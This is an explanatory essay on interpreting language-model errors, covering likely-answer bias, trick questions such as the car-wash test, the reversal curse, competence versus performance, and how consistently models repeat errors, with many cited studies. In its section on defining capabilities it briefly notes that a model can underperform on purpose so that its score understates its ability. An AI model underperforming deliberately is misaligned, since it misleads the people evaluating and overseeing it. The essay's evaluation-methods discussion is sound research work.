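The main test in "Embers of Autoregression" used a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Decoding it takes the same steps whatever the message says. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a sentence from a news site, and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. To make the improbable versions, the researchers replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, in both letters and tokens, and then shuffled the order, so length can't easily explain the difference. GPT-4's mistakes tended to be fluent. In one message, it changed the invented name "Annathon" to "Annabeth".

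The same bias can produce counting errors. GPT-4 correctly counted a list of 30 letters but also answered 30 for a list of 29, and 30 appears much more often in text than 29. It also did better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, such as the same cipher with a shift of two places.

Those results are now dated. So is the follow-up on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but it shows what written working changes. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 still decoded only 47% of the least probable messages, compared with 92% of the most probable. On other tasks, it handled rare versions almost as well as common ones. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for the usual first letters, but wrote far more working for the rare version. Extra working can evidently make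 up for an unlikely task, though accuracy scores don't measure how much working the model needed.

Smaller models of 2026 still make errors that fit this pattern. According to *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Qwen 32B, a mid-sized model, answered "12" in 85% of cases when given a list of 11 items. *LinguDistill* (2026) compares two versions of a small model that reads text in pictures. On 50 items containing meaningless text, the version with the stronger language component failed 11, often by turning the text into real words, while the other failed 4. Neither result comes from a leading model, and 50 items is a small sample. The bias should shrink as models improve at a task, since it only affects the choice between answers that the model has not ruled out.

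That limits what we can infer about general capability from a model's pull towards commonplace answers. In principle, the pull could affect any task with an unusual correct answer, which includes most research, but it does not prevent a model from reaching original results when it has room to work. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, supplied the main ideas for a new spanning-tree algorithm.

### A familiar question overrides the one asked

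In an old riddle, a boy's father has just died, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "he's my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. Models from 2024 often gave this answer even when the riddle had been changed to say that the surgeon was the boy's father. The original riddle appears many times in the training text. Nearly every word of the altered version matches it, and the model gives too little weight to the one word that differs. A model can make this kind of mistake even if the wrong answer is uncommon in general, as long as it is the usual answer to a question that looks similar.

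The best-known example from 2026 is an everyday question. In February, a user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test in which only five of 53 models answered correctly every time.

To find out how the error arises, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models favoured walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that treated the car as required should favour driving to the car wash at any distance. But in every model, the preference for walking changed with distance in nearly the same way for both trips. The need to bring the car only shifted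 that preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount. In six models this shift was too small to outweigh a short distance, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh answered correctly, but mainly because it had little preference for walking on either trip.

So a correct answer to a trick question can also mislead. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp. The edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the sensible answer. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the more demanding option almost every time it was necessary, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't. People chose it unnecessarily in about 10% of ratings, and across ten models the rate ranged from 12% to 39%. When something had to be physically present, as in the car wash question, the models also missed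 the requirement in 27% of answers, and GPT-5.4 missed it in about half.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, report much worse figures for newer models. Their questions seem to call for a calculation with the numbers given, but they contain an impossibility, such as a plan to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. The researchers kept rewriting questions until a strong model failed them, so these figures don't show how often the models make such errors in everyday use.

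Wu and colleagues argue that models have the relevant common sense but fail to apply it, since they can often state the obstacle once the distracting task is removed. This is probably right for many errors. But the researchers ran that check on cases where the model had noticed the problem and gone along with the request anyway, so it is weak evidence about cases where the model never noticed.

They also found that changing the prompt removed much of the problem, and Jo (2026) found the same in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the car wash question in all 20 tries with a bare prompt, but passed in 85% of tries when told to set out the situation and task before answering. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that with the same instruction, Sonnet 4.6 passed 100% of the time when the instruction was used alone,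 but only 0% to 30% of the time when it was placed inside a long commercial prompt.

Li and colleagues are more doubtful about such fixes, with good reason. If every test question contains a trap, a prompt that makes the model always assume there is one will appear to work. They used their pairs to test three prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations gave a reliable improvement, which was small.

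All of these tests used models older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so they don't establish how often the best models of December 2026 make this mistake. Any problem that closely resembles a more common one could cause the same mistake, including problems in medicine, law or programming that have nothing to do with car washes. A user may not notice, because the answer would be right for the more common problem.

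### Facts learned in only one direction

Someone who learns that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer can normally also say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. Fame might explain the gap, since far more text begins with Tom Cruise than with his mother, so the study also tested models trained on invented facts. Each fact appeared in only one order, either name before description or description before name. When asked in the reverse order, the models did no better than chance.

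Training a model on "A is B" adjusts what it predicts after A but does not automatically adjust what it predicts after B. If no training text puts B first, nothing else in training will adjust those predictions.

Berglund and colleagues noted that a model reverses a fact easily when the fact is in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in controlled experiments and found that adding inferences drawn from the facts to the training text closed much of the gap between facts learned in training and facts given in the prompt. The failure therefore lies in how a model stores and retrieves what it learned in training, not in whether it understands that being someone's mother implies having a child. Reasoning models may be able to work around it by listing candidate children and checking each one in the direction they learned, from child to mother. The celebrity example is no longer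 a useful test of new models, because so many articles about it give the answer in both directions.

### Too little computation before the answer

A model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer does a limited amount of computation. To follow a ball hidden under one of five cups while someone swaps them, the model has to work out each swap from the result of the one before. With enough swaps, a model that must name the final cup immediately runs out of layers. If it can write down the ball's position after each swap, each new token gets another pass through the layers, which can start from the position already written. Theoretical work that Millière and Rathkopf cite suggests that each added step widens the range of problems a model can solve.

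Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can repeat part of its internal computation before it produces a word. One test sentence described someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the missing word after a few repetitions, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The model and the sentence were the same throughout, so the first answer would have been a poor guide to what the model could do.

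By late 2026 the leading models routinely write out their working, so errors from too little working appear mainly when someone reduces it. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, made more errors on easy items at its low setting. More working doesn't fix every error. Kelly and colleagues found that it helped only to a limited extent with pictures, and Li and colleagues found that telling models to think step by step made almost no difference to how well they tracked hidden requirements.

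### Telling the causes apart

Hidden letters and repetitive strings cause errors only in tasks that depend on exact characters. The reversal problem affects facts that a model must recall in a different order from the one it saw in training. Too little computation can cause errors in many subjects, but these go away when the model can write out intermediate steps. The bias toward likely answers and familiar questions isn't limited in these ways, so an error caused by it is a better reason to check the model's work on other tasks.

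A model that finds three e's in "seventeen" might lack the letters, favour a common number or have answered too quickly. An investigator can separate these by changing one feature of the item and holding the rest fixed:

| Suspected cause | What to change | What to hold fixed | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden letters | how the software cuts the word into tokens | the word and the question | accuracy changes with the cuts |
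| Likely answer | how common the correct answer is | the procedure, length and number of tokens | accuracy is higher when the answer is common |
| Familiar question | the one fact that makes this case different | all the other wording | the model's answer stays the same when it should change |
| One-way fact | whether the prompt contains the fact | the question | the error disappears when it does |
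| Too little computation | how much working the model may write | the item | the error disappears with more working |

Changing only one feature of a task is hard. Putting hyphens between the letters of a word changes its tokens, but Uzan and Pinter point out that it also makes the text longer and unlike anything common in training. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* reports that models counted random strings more accurately than other list items, although the random strings took about four times as many tokens. This is evidence against the idea that more tokens make counting harder, but random strings are also easier to tell apart, which could have helped.

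Li and colleagues had the same difficulty. Only 4 of 100 pairs they audited from their first benchmark differed in the intended fact and little else, so they built a second set under stricter rules. To see whether stating the requirement helped, they compared a clause about the couch being too heavy to carry with an equally long clause about the colour of its cover. The irrelevant clause had almost no effect, so any improvement came from the content of the useful clause, not its length.

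The marking nearly went wrong too. A grading model that had been told about the hidden requirement rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to versions of the task without it. When the instructions left the requirement out, the same grader made no mistakes.

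## Does a failure show a missing ability or an obstacle to using it?

Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures on the car wash question went away once the prompt told it to set out the situation first. Perhaps the model could already solve such problems and something had kept it from doing so, or perhaps the longer prompt supplied part of the reasoning. The same question arises whenever a failure goes away under different conditions, and researchers have argued about it in work on grammar, analogies and puzzles.

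### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they do with it on a given occasion. Speakers lose track of long sentences, get distracted and change course halfway, and Chomsky did not want a theory of grammar to describe these accidents. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how linguists have since used the distinction to dismiss language models, arguing that the models capture only how people use language and not the knowledge behind it.

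Developmental psychologists have the same problem with children. A three-year-old who fails a test about other people's beliefs may not understand what beliefs are, or may be unable to follow the question. Hu and Frank (2024) point out in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that arguments about the age at which an ability appears often depend on what else the test requires. Comparative psychologists worry about it too. An animal that ignores a mark on its face in a mirror may not recognise itself, or may not care about the mark.

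Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers comparing people with machines had neglected the distinction between performance and competence. Firestone wrote about programs that classify images and called for "species-fair" comparisons, which put people and machines under equivalent constraints so that a superficial difference in the test isn't mistaken for a deep difference in ability.

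According to Millière and Rathkopf, psychologists who study people use the distinction to recognise both that a good score may not reflect competence and that a bad score may not reflect incompetence, but researchers who study language models almost always give only the first warning. For example, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, list 21 concerns about treating AI systems as human-like, and suggest that better performance may simply strengthen the illusion of a mind.

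Millière and Rathkopf call it a form of anthropocentric bias to take every failure as proof that a model lacks the competence. By this they mean judging models by human standards without justifying those standards. Another form of the bias is dismissing a model's success because the model reached the answer in a way that people don't. They accept that a model which looks up sums in a memorised table can't add, since it would fail on any sum outside the table. But a model with a general method can add, even if no person uses that method.

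They based their charge on an impression of the field rather than a count of papers, and it is probably less accurate now than it was in 2024. Wu and colleagues, for example, argued that models that answered car wash questions incorrectly did have the relevant common sense.

### Three kinds of obstacle

An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires that is not part of the ability it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf count a requirement as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability. A requirement can be trivial for people but a serious obstacle for a model, so intuition is a poor guide to which requirements matter. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the cause of a failure lies in the parts of the system that produce its successes or somewhere else.

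The second kind of obstacle is a limit on how much computation a model can do while answering, for example when it has no room to write out its working. Similarly, a student may fail to solve a problem in their head but solve it at once with pen and paper.

Finally, one mechanism inside the system can interfere with another. A bilingual child may miss a word in one language because the word from the other gets in the way. The best evidence that this happens in neural networks comes from small ones trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 7 makes 4. Such a network first memorises the sums in its training set and later develops a general method. For a while it contains both, and the memorised answers spoil its results on new sums. It does well on new sums only after further training removes the memorised answers.

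Interference is a weaker excuse for a failure than the other two kinds of obstacle. An examiner can reword a question or allow more intermediate steps, but if the competing mechanism is part of the finished model, nobody can remove it without changing the model. The competence is then real in the sense that an engineer could find it, but it is of little use to anyone who asks the model a question.

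### Asking about grammar

You can test whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects by asking it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Or you can compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences. Answering the question takes more than grammar, because the model also has to work out what "better" means, compare two quoted sentences and reply with a 1 or a 2.

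Several linguists had drawn strong conclusions from asking models about sentences. Roni Katzir, for instance, asked ChatGPT to compare sentences in 2023 and argued from its answer that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether asking a model agrees with comparing the probabilities it assigns. They tested six models, the largest of them versions of GPT-3.5, on 735 pairs of sentences that differed in one point of grammar and on other pairs that differed in plausibility, such as an archer releasing an arrow versus an archer releasing an interview. Comparing probabilities nearly always scored at least as well as any of three ways of asking.

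Hu and Levy's most telling experiment asked models which word was most likely to come next in a sentence. A model's probabilities are its predictions of the next word, so its answer should match them exactly, and any mismatch must come from the way it was asked. There were mismatches, and they tended to grow as the wording of the question moved further from plain continuation of the sentence. Because the ability was not in doubt, the experiment measured the obstacle to using it. Hu and Frank then found that more demanding test formats lowered scores on four kinds of task, including analogies and word prediction, with the largest losses in small models.

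Katzir rejects this distinction for language models. He argues that a person who garbles a sentence can recover with more time, but a model gains nothing from more time or resources, so its behaviour directly reflects its competence. That was a fair description of models that had to answer at once, but it is no longer true, because reasoning models do improve when given more time to work through a problem.

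A better objection to the probability method is that what counts as auxiliary depends on what you want to know. Judging sentences on request is a distraction if you are testing whether a model has picked up the rules of English. But proofreading requires that ability, so low scores on it are a real weakness in a model you want to use as a proofreader. The method also requires access to a model's probabilities. OpenAI removed the option to look up arbitrary probabilities from one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. For models that only return text, asking may be the only method available.

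### Nested sentences

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" agrees with "keys", and a clause with its own subject and verb separates them. Such sentences are hard for both people and language models, but *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz et al., 2022) found that people chose the right verb more often.

Andrew Lampinen (2023) noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences, with nothing to indicate that the experiment was about grammar. Lampinen put a few worked examples before each test sentence, which was still less help than the people had received. According to Millière and Rathkopf's account, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. Lampinen also reanalyzed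 the human data and found that people may have started out no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

It is much more likely that the examples showed the models which of their existing skills to use than that they taught them a new one. The examples can't have supplied the answers, because the test sentences were different and some were more complex, and a few examples are very little to learn a grammatical rule from. This is the clearest of the disputes, and it was settled when someone gave both sides comparable help.

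### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

If ABC changes to ABE, what should MNO change to? The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. Webb and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-3 matched or beat the average person on a range of such problems. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) suspected that the models were relying on the familiar alphabet, so they rewrote the problems with the letters in a new order. If the alphabet begins G D V M C T X H, then GDV changes to GDC, and MCT should change to MCH. The reasoning is the same, but the training text contains no such alphabet. The models' scores fell, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

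Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that the shuffled version also requires counting, which models of that time did badly. To move two places along an unfamiliar alphabet, the model has to keep count of positions. When GPT-4 could write and run a short program to do the counting, it handled the shuffled problems too. Millière and Rathkopf agree with this reply. They note that people also have to keep count, but can look back at the alphabet while they do it.

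The program is fair help because, although it can move a letter two places, the model still had to find that rule in the example. So the fall in scores is poor evidence that the models couldn't reason by analogy. But Lewis and Mitchell were right that a person can find the rule and apply it to an unfamiliar alphabet without a computer, and that these models could not do both reliably. This matters to users because an ability that works only on familiar material is less useful than the original scores suggested, whichever component fails.

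### Puzzles with thousands of moves

The most heated of these arguments began in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved short versions of the puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain length. Near that length they also wrote out less of their reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Many readers took these results as proof that the models do not really reason.

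Alex Lawsen, writing with the model Claude Opus, raised two objections in a reply. The first was that some solutions were too long for the models to write out. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for fifteen disks. At five tokens a move, that solution needs over 160,000 tokens, and the models had a limit of 64,000. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, the models wrote correct ones. The second objection was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be left with someone else's partner unless their own is there. With a boat for three, this is impossible for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and counted the models' answers as failures.

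The objection about unsolvable cases is correct, and those results should be thrown out. But it doesn't explain why the models also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in eleven crossings. The objection about length also leaves some failures unexplained, because accuracy was already near zero with ten disks, which need only about 5,000 tokens, well within the limit. Writing the program is not a fair substitute for the original task. The standard solution is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks, so a model could reproduce it from memory.

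Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They let the models solve the tower in stages, which removed the limit on output, but the models still ran into trouble at around eight disks. On river crossings that have a solution, the models managed more than 100 pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because that many pairs need a boat with at least four seats, and with four seats a simple routine always works, in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back until everyone is across. The version with three pairs and two seats takes more thought, although it is much shorter.

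Even a model that rarely makes mistakes would fail on long solutions. If each move is right 99.9% of the time, the model has a 77% chance of a perfect solution with eight disks, 36% with ten and practically no chance with fifteen. A small, steady error rate would therefore produce a sudden collapse, although this doesn't explain why the models wrote less working near the collapse. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) asked a small model for one move at a time, so it never had to write a long solution. They gave it the rule for choosing a move and took a vote among repeated answers. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake.

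In 2025, these models lacked the ability to carry out a known procedure hundreds of times in a row without supervision. This limitation would matter in bookkeeping, for example, but it is much narrower than an inability to reason, and voting on each move largely got around it.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from a success, whereas the earlier examples started from a failure that somebody then excused. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. A person who gave that explanation would be unlikely to make that mistake. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades meant to look like prosperous settlements.

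Their argument is about why exams work. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a handful of questions will expose the mistake. Let f*(x) be 1 if example x really is a haiku and 0 if not, and let f(x) be the test taker's verdict. Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone set S as a smallest set of examples for which this holds:

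if a human's f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f* everywhere

A person who answers the keystone questions about a concept correctly will also answer the other questions about it correctly. The same is true of models only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" uses the term "potemkin understanding" for cases where a model answers the keystone questions correctly but gets others wrong.

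*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. The paper reports a 55% failure rate for classifying examples, but this is double the actual share of wrong answers, which was about 28%. The rate was doubled so that random guessing, which gets half of these questions wrong, would score 100%. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that the doubling inflates the numbers. Adjusting for guessing is reasonable, but the result will badly mislead readers who take 55% for the share of wrong answers.

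The same post objects, more importantly, that people can often define concepts they can't apply. Many students can state the rules of the sonnet but can't write one. Mancoridis and colleagues answer this with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. But they did not give the tasks to people, so nobody knows how large the gap between defining and applying would be in humans. Cameron Buckner calls the danger here "anthropofabulation", which means scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he complains that critics of AI examine the machine's performance closely but assume the human's without checking it.

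Some of the failures may come from obstacles to using an ability. Rhyme, for example, depends on sound, which a model can only infer from text. Limited computation seems a poor explanation, though, because DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did no better than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 at producing examples and did worse at editing them.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately which of the two it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini under 2%. These rates are half the published scores, which double the raw rate. A model with a wrong but stable idea of a concept would not contradict itself, so GPT-4o's problem was at least partly inconsistency. o3-mini's low rate shows that this inconsistency isn't inherent to language models.

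When a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it, we can safely conclude that defining and applying are separate abilities in that model and need separate tests. The evidence does not show that the model lacks the concept altogether. The keystone argument applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. If models misunderstand in unfamiliar ways, a mistake that would show that a student is confused doesn't prove that a model is.

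### Can every failure be excused?

Critics can object that a defender will always find an obstacle to blame, such as a badly worded question, too little room to work out the answer, or interference from another mechanism. If no failure ever counts as evidence of a missing ability, the claim that the model is competent can't be disproved and is hardly worth making.

It is fair to object to excusing every error. Excusing them all amounts to assuming that weak and able models are equally likely to err. They would then also be equally likely to answer correctly, so a correct answer would be no evidence of ability either.

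A good excuse for a model's failure makes a prediction that could turn out to be false, so it has to name the conditions under which the model would succeed. Webb and colleagues' excuse implied that GPT-4 would solve the shuffled analogies once it no longer had to count. If it had still failed, that would have been evidence against the excuse.

Some failures do show a missing ability. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones miss* describes 2026 research on models of different sizes trained on the same tasks. Some small models never reliably learned tasks that were rare in their training text, even after extremely long training, so rewording the question would not bring out those skills.

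### What it is to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose roughly that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He might have the ability even if he fails in a dark room, and he might lack it if he succeeds because he has already seen these particular vases with their labels.

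A model is "trying" to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. This does not require the model to have a will. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing whether the output changes when a relevant part of the question changes, and stays the same when an irrelevant part changes. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should give a different answer for 24 + 34, and the same answer if the question uses the word "plus". If the prompt also contains the instruction "Whatever I ask, output 57", the answer is right but will not change with the numbers, so it is no evidence that the model can add.

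An evaluator then follows these steps:

1. Collect many questions that call for the ability.
2. Put them to the model under several sets of conditions, such as different prompts or amounts of working.
3. Discard the outputs that fail the test for trying.
4. Credit the model with the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the outputs that remain.

A model that developers have trained to refuse harmful requests may still be able to fulfill them, because the training mostly changes how often it tries. A model can also underperform deliberately, in which case its low score understates its ability.

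The account is less useful for interpreting failures, because an evaluator can never try every prompt. One good set of conditions is enough to prove an ability, but failing to find one only makes the ability less likely. Harding and Sharadin propose a small amount of further training as a practical substitute for trying every prompt. If a model learns a task with very little training compared with its original training, it probably had most of the ability already.

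Discarding failed attempts is the more serious weakness. In the surgeon riddle, the model still answers "his mother" when the crucial fact changes, so by this test it was not trying to answer the question, and its mistake is not counted. Yet users should worry about the model missing the changed fact. Harding and Sharadin partly allow for this. They advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, and they recommend reporting how often it tries, which is the figure to check for failures like the riddle.

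### When an excuse is legitimate

Blaming a failure on an obstacle requires evidence beyond the failure itself. In a 2-back task, the test taker sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter two places earlier. GPT-3.5 did worse as the distance grew from one place to three, and an earlier study concluded that it had a limited working memory, as people do. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2025) tested a range of open models and found that at least part of their difficulty was in understanding the instructions and sticking to them. Low scores fit either explanation, so choosing between them requires measuring the supposed obstacle separately, as Hu and Levy did with word prediction.

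If an obstacle caused the failure, removing it should restore success, but the help used to remove it must not contain the answer. Worked examples, extra time and a calculator can all be fair, depending on the ability being tested. A hint that there is a trap is not fair if spotting the trap is the whole task. One check is to give the same help on items where the correct answer is different, as Li and colleagues did with their paired questions. Another is to give the help to a much weaker model. If that model also starts to succeed, the success probably comes from the help.

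When models are compared with people, both should get equivalent help, though not necessarily identical conditions. Harding and Sharadin argue that each model should be tested under the conditions that suit it best, even if each needs a different prompt. The same reasoning applies to people, who may need a practice round where a model needs an example. Unequal preparation can also distort comparisons between models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* argues that one family of models may look better than another only because its training included more material resembling the test. It proposes training every model on the same relevant material before comparing them.

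The four disputes meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Failure | Is there separate evidence of the obstacle? | Did removing it restore success without giving the answer? | Did people get equivalent help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar on request | yes, from word prediction | largely | not needed, as the claim is about models only |
| Nested sentences | some, as people also did badly before practice | yes | yes, people had more |
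| Shuffled alphabet | yes, models were known to count badly | yes, the program only counted | roughly, people could look back at the alphabet |
| Tower of Hanoi, fifteen disks | yes, the solution exceeded the output limit | no, the program was a textbook one | not tested |
| Tower of Hanoi, eight to ten disks | no, the solution fitted within the limit | only with the rule supplied and one move at a time | not tested |

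The argument that an obstacle kept the model from using an ability it has is as strong as such arguments get for nested sentences. It fails for the puzzles with eight to ten disks, at least if the ability in question is carrying out a long procedure alone. Deciding whether it holds for the misapplied concepts would take human scores on the same tasks and, for instance, a version of the rhyming task that gives each word's pronunciation without revealing which words rhyme. Nobody has done this work yet.

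## Does a model make the same errors every time?

A model that fails an item once may not fail it again, but asking whether the failure shows a missing ability or an obstacle assumes that it would. A slip is an error on an item that the model usually gets right, like a typing mistake in a familiar word. A systematic error recurs whenever the model is given the item or a close variant of it. Neither a single wrong answer nor a total score is enough to tell the two apart.

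Suppose model A has the same 97% chance of getting each item right, while model B always fails the same 3% of items and gets the rest right. Both average 97%. If each model attempts every item ten times, model A has a 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, chance of getting a given item right all ten times, so it fails about a quarter of the items at least once. Model B fails only 3% of the items, and it fails them on all ten attempts.

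Even one retry is informative. After an error, model A has a 3% chance of failing the same item again, while model B will certainly fail it again. If these were the only two possibilities, a second failure would multiply the odds that the model is B rather than A by about 33.

Repeating the prompt isn't always enough. With the random draw switched off, a model usually gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, so an unlucky error can look systematic. An error may also recur with one wording and vanish with another. An investigator therefore has to reword the item as well as repeat it:

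| Same prompt again | New wordings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| usually right | usually right | a slip |
| wrong | right | something about that wording or picture |
| wrong | wrong | a missing skill, or an obstacle in every version |

A model that is right about half the time on every wording of a question doesn't fit any of these rows. It may have part of the skill, or it may be guessing between two answers.

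### Items, wordings and repeats

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, divides the variation in scores by source. If one model answers many items in several wordings, several times each, and every answer counts as 1 or 0, then:

total variance = variance between items + variance between wordings of an item + variance between repeats of a wording

Models A and B have the same total variance, 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0291. All of model A's variance is between repeats, and all of model B's is between items. If a third model always failed the same 3% of each item's wordings, all of its variance would be between wordings.

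Researchers can use these variances to plan a test. The generalizability coefficient, G, is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between items:

G = V_item ÷ (V_item + V_wording ÷ n_w + V_repeat ÷ (n_w × n_r))

Here n_w is the number of wordings of each item and n_r is the number of repeats of each wording. Suppose the three variances are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.04. With a single answer per item, G is 0.40. Ten repeats of one wording raise it to 0.63, but ten wordings asked once each raise it to 0.87, because repeating a prompt can't average out the effect of its wording. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, also makes the point that agreement between runs supports conclusions only about the prompt and model used.

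Some of the variation between repeats may come from the marking. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) used a model to judge converted database code. The model changed its verdict on 16.2% of the items it judged again, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

### Sixteen tries at an easy question

Kelly and colleagues designed their benchmark of easy items to measure consistency. From six tries at each item, they estimated how often a model would be right on four tries at each of the four near-copies in a family. If a model is right on c of the six tries at an item, the chance that four tries picked from the six are all right is:

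C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from c. The result is 1 for six correct tries, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. Multiplying the results for the four near-copies gives the chance of sixteen correct answers.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but would get all sixteen tries right in only 86% of families on average. That figure would be about 60% if all their errors were slips spread evenly over the items, 97% if a model that failed one version always failed the other three, and 88% if each error recurred on its own version but had no connection with the other versions. The real figure is closest to the last of these, which suggests that errors tend to recur on the same version without carrying over to the others.

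The study also found that, among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four versions. Different models tended to fail the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together had 11 wrong answers.

The published figures also show how often four tries at the same item would agree:

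| Model and setting | Right on one try | All four right | Mixed | All four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model, slips only | 97.8% | 91.5% | 8.5% | almost 0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8% | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 90.7% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 95.6% | 93.8% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 68.7% | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% |

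Much like model B, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting rarely slips on these items, and nearly all of its errors recur. At the low setting it slips often, but it gets the same share of items wrong four times out of four. More working seems to have removed its slips but not its consistent failures. Other leading models have a more even mixture of the two. Across all 18 models, consistent failures and changeable answers each account for about half of the families that fall short.

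Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, the cause is rarely a missing capability, because the models solve nearly every family at least once in sixteen tries. That standard is so lenient that someone guessing among four possible answers would meet it 99% of the time. A model that can count separate keys but not keys bunched on a ring would also meet it if one version showed the keys apart. The result is evidence against a complete inability to count, but it doesn't rule out a narrower gap that only some pictures expose.

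Kelly and colleagues had a model sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). A second model attributed almost the same share to perception. Of the 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses. In the larger pool of questions the benchmark came from, people did best on pictures (84%) and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%). The models had the opposite order on the final items, scoring 83% on pictures and 98% on mathematics and rules.

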